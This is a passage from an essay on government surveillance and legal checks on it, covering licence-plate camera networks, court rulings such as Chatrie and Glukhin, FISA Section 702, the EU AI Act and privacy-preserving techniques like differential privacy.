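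These methods also affect citizens. In September 2026 Cox reported that Border Patrol units were analyzing Americans' financial data and having local police stop people who were not suspected of any particular crime. Quintin (2026), in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, argues that the surveillance industry's data will tempt anti-democratic politicians for as long as the industry exists. The wartime registers support this, since their makers could not choose who would use them later.

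### Cameras that remember every car

Police have long written down the licence plates of suspicious cars. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, sells cameras that photograph every passing car and software that reads the plate and notes features such as colour and make. According to Alston and Carugati, the network has about 90,000 cameras in some 6,000 towns and cities and reads around 20 billion plates a month. The United States has roughly 285 million registered vehicles, so the network reads each one about 70 times a month on average.

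The cameras mostly belong to local projects, but police can share their data across the country. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Local police elsewhere have run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents, sometimes in states that forbid such help. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars may therefore have increased the central government's power without intending to.

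No comprehensive federal law governs networks of license-plate cameras. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed Norfolk, Virginia, to keep its 176 Flock cameras. They had recorded one of the two plaintiffs 526 times in about four and a half months, but the judge found that they did not reveal enough of anyone's movements to count as a search. By that reasoning, the network could become unconstitutional if the city added enough cameras.

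### What Congress and the Supreme Court have done

Five months later, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of a different kind of tracking. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it held that police conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained phone location data from Google. In 2019 a man who appeared to be talking on a phone had robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police had no other leads, so they got a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. After narrowing the list in two further steps, they identified Okello Chatrie. Google's records showed where a phone was about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. The court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to these records and rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to matter.

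The vote was six to three. Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that police can still get location histories with a valid warrant. The case did not involve purchased data, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that people give up their privacy by using an app, which is part of the legal case for buying the data without a warrant. The same month, according to Techdirt, the court ruled eight to one for a regulator that had fined AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations.

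Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026 after what *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as a months-long standoff over privacy and the future of the top intelligence office.

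*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because a special court had approved the programme for a year in March, and the law lets such approvals run until they expire, probably in March 2027. Some members of both parties want to restore the law by adding it to the annual defence bill. Baratta objects in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that this would pass it before the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes office in January.

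Oversight has still changed how the FBI uses the data. Its searches for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, as the bureau tightened its internal rules and Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. Searches rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, an increase the intelligence agencies described as slight in their report. People abroad gain little from this oversight, and the warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans.

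### Europe's limits and exceptions

The European Union banned some uses of AI in advance. Since February 2025 its AI Act has forbidden police to use face recognition on live video of public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. The Act also bans software that infers people's religion or political opinions from their faces or other biometric data, and the indiscriminate scraping of the internet to build face databases.

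Police have more freedom when they search recorded video. The AI Act treats these searches as "high-risk", so police must usually get approval within 48 hours and cannot search without a link to a crime. These rules were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and the European Parliament and national governments backed that date in the spring of 2026. The delay matters because police often don't need to identify protesters on the spot. Chinese police found many of the White Paper protesters afterwards.

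The largest gap in the AI Act is national security. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for defence or national security, so an intelligence agency can use AI in ways that the Act prohibits for the police. Governments also have some freedom to decide what counts as national security, although European courts can review their reasons.

Hungary soon tested the European rules. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition. Legal experts said the law violated the AI Act, but nobody blocked it before the march in June. More than 100,000 people came anyway, and the police later said they would not punish them. The size of the crowd seems to have protected people sooner than European law could.

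Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Data Protection Act 2018 exempts the intelligence agencies from most data protection duties when national security requires it, and a minister's certificate is normally enough to prove the need. In 2024 Parliament also loosened the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as some public posts. Agencies used to need a minister's warrant, approved by a senior judge, to keep such data. Now they don't need a minister's approval, and once a judge has approved a category of datasets, the agency can add more datasets to it. Judges still review the system and people can complain to a special tribunal, but they are unlikely to complain if they don't know that an agency holds their data.

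The clearest European ruling on face recognition, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), came too late to help the man who brought the case. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and apparently used face recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him in the metro, where cameras seem to have recognized him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights decided that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and said that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester had no place in a democratic society.

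By then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. The court could still rule on events from before Russia left, but it could not make Russia pay Glukhin or change its cameras. The court's reasoning binds the 46 countries that remain, so the ruling now protects protesters mainly in countries whose governments are willing to comply when they lose a case.

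### Why legal correction may fall behind

Alston and Carugati give the strongest reason to doubt that good institutions are enough. They use "opacity" to mean how much of people's lives the state cannot see in practice, which depends on law, the state's technology and what people do to protect themselves. New surveillance reduces opacity, and courts and legislatures may later restore some of it. They accept that these corrections can be real and can even go too far, but argue, for three reasons, that mistakes in favour of surveillance last longer than mistakes in favour of privacy.

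One problem is delay. Police act on the data while courts are still deciding whether the police may have it, and a later ruling rarely reopens those cases. Chatrie waited seven years for his answer. A lower court had agreed early that the warrant was unconstitutional, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

New limits also usually cover future collection but not existing files. ICE, for example, got the tax addresses before the judge ruled. Data also spreads, and a rule for one agency may not bind another that can reach the same database. In Oregon, for instance, a lawsuit alleges that the state police let federal immigration officers search state records for years despite a law meant to prevent it.

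Correcting government surveillance can take years, as it did with Americans' phone records. By 2006, the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' calls in bulk under a law Congress had passed in 2001. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Even under the narrower programme that replaced it, the agency collected more than 434 million records in 2018.

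Delay would matter less if new tools arrived at a steady pace. Alston and Carugati believe the pace is increasing and that institutions must therefore eventually fall behind. For example, if new tools take two units of opacity from people in the first year, three in the second, four in the third and so on, while courts and legislatures can restore four a year, the institutions keep up for three years. By the end of the sixth year people are six units worse off, and the gap grows faster every year after that.

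This conclusion depends on institutions never getting faster. The Supreme Court took nearly four decades after its early decisions on the third-party doctrine to set the first major limit on it, in 2018, and only eight more years to extend that limit to Google's records. Two intervals are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that a court can move faster once it has a principle to apply. A legislature could go further by requiring approval before an agency buys a new system.

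Alston and Carugati also note that people can adopt encryption much faster than a legislature can act. They don't think experts can say how much opacity is right, because the same person may want the police to find a kidnapped child but not to read her own messages. They object that officials and suppliers are settling the question one purchase at a time, without putting it to voters.

### When courts and cities stopped a system

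Institutions have sometimes stopped surveillance outright. The Dutch government had a system called SyRI that combined records on taxes, debts, housing and benefits to find people likely to commit welfare fraud. It used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The government switched SyRI off and did not appeal. But four years later parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI".

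Jamaica's experience was more encouraging. In 2019 its Supreme Court struck down a law that would have required everyone, under threat of prosecution, to give fingerprints or other biometric data for a national identity system. Parliament replaced it in 2021 with a voluntary scheme that still gave the state a modern register.

In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for with face recognition and where to use it. The force wrote stricter rules and started using the technology again. This is how a shackled Leviathan should work, since the court required limits but left the police with a useful tool, though people who want a ban may count it as a defeat.

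Cities can act faster than courts because they can refuse to pay for a technology. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019. Five years later, the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had got around the ban by asking other forces to run searches for them. In 2025 Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract with the camera company Flock after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Flock took down most of its cameras, then put them back up without permission. The city ordered it to remove them again and covered them in the meantime.

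A city can cover its cameras, but it has much less control over data already held elsewhere. San Francisco's ban did not apply to neighbouring police forces, and Evanston could not take back what federal agents had already seen. This supports Alston and Carugati's account of how data spreads, and suggests that stopping a system before it collects anything is much more effective than restricting it afterwards.

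### Useful answers from less data

People in democracies ask for much of this surveillance. Alston and Carugati cite alerts for abducted children, easier tax returns and plate readers that recover stolen cars. Without Google's data, the police might never have found the man who robbed the credit union. The US government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702.

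Better AI could also make the state fairer. Bullock and colleagues describe how the American tax authority audits many poor families who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. A more capable system could take unusual circumstances into account before starting an audit, and could also check the complicated returns of the rich. Whether it is used this way depends on whom the government chooses to investigate.

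Many of these jobs do not require officials to see a whole dataset. Bullock and colleagues point to work on "structured transparency", which lets someone learn a particular fact while hiding the rest of the data and controlling how they use the answer. With a digital passport like Buterin's, for example, a bar can learn that a customer is over 18 without learning her name.

Two agencies can compare lists in a similar way. Suppose a benefits office wants to know which claimants also appear on a payroll list. In a simple version of private set intersection, the two offices turn each name into a number, x. The benefits office raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and the payroll office raises its numbers to another, b, using arithmetic that makes this very hard to reverse. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Since (xᵃ)ᵇ equals (xᵇ)ᵃ, a name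 on both lists produces the same final number. The benefits office can then investigate the matches without seeing the rest of the payroll.

Differential privacy protects people in published statistics by adding random noise to the figures, so that nobody can tell from them whether any one person is in the data. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and a simple count will be off by ten people on average.

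The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census, adding random noise to the published counts. This hides individuals but cannot hide where a large group lives. An error of ten makes a count of twelve people on a city block nearly useless, but it hardly matters in a district of 30,000. Strong enough noise would have made the bureau's wartime maps of Japanese Americans much less accurate block by block, though the army could still have learned which districts to empty. The bureau also still holds the original answers, and only the law protects them.

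Plate readers allow a simpler design, in which a camera compares each plate with a list of stolen cars and wanted people, alerts the police to a match and deletes everything else. New Hampshire requires police to delete plates within three minutes if they produce no match, while Flock normally keeps them for 30 days. Under the shorter limit, though, police who learn a murderer's plate number the next morning cannot look up where the car went. Google made a similar choice when it moved users' location histories onto their phones, which left it largely unable to answer warrants like the one in Chatrie's case, including those for serious crimes.

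All of these designs depend on the government accepting less information than it could have. A narrow question can also be abusive, such as which civil servants on a list attended a protest. Deletion protects people best against a change of government, because new rulers can repeal the three-minute limit but cannot recover the plates the cameras have already deleted.
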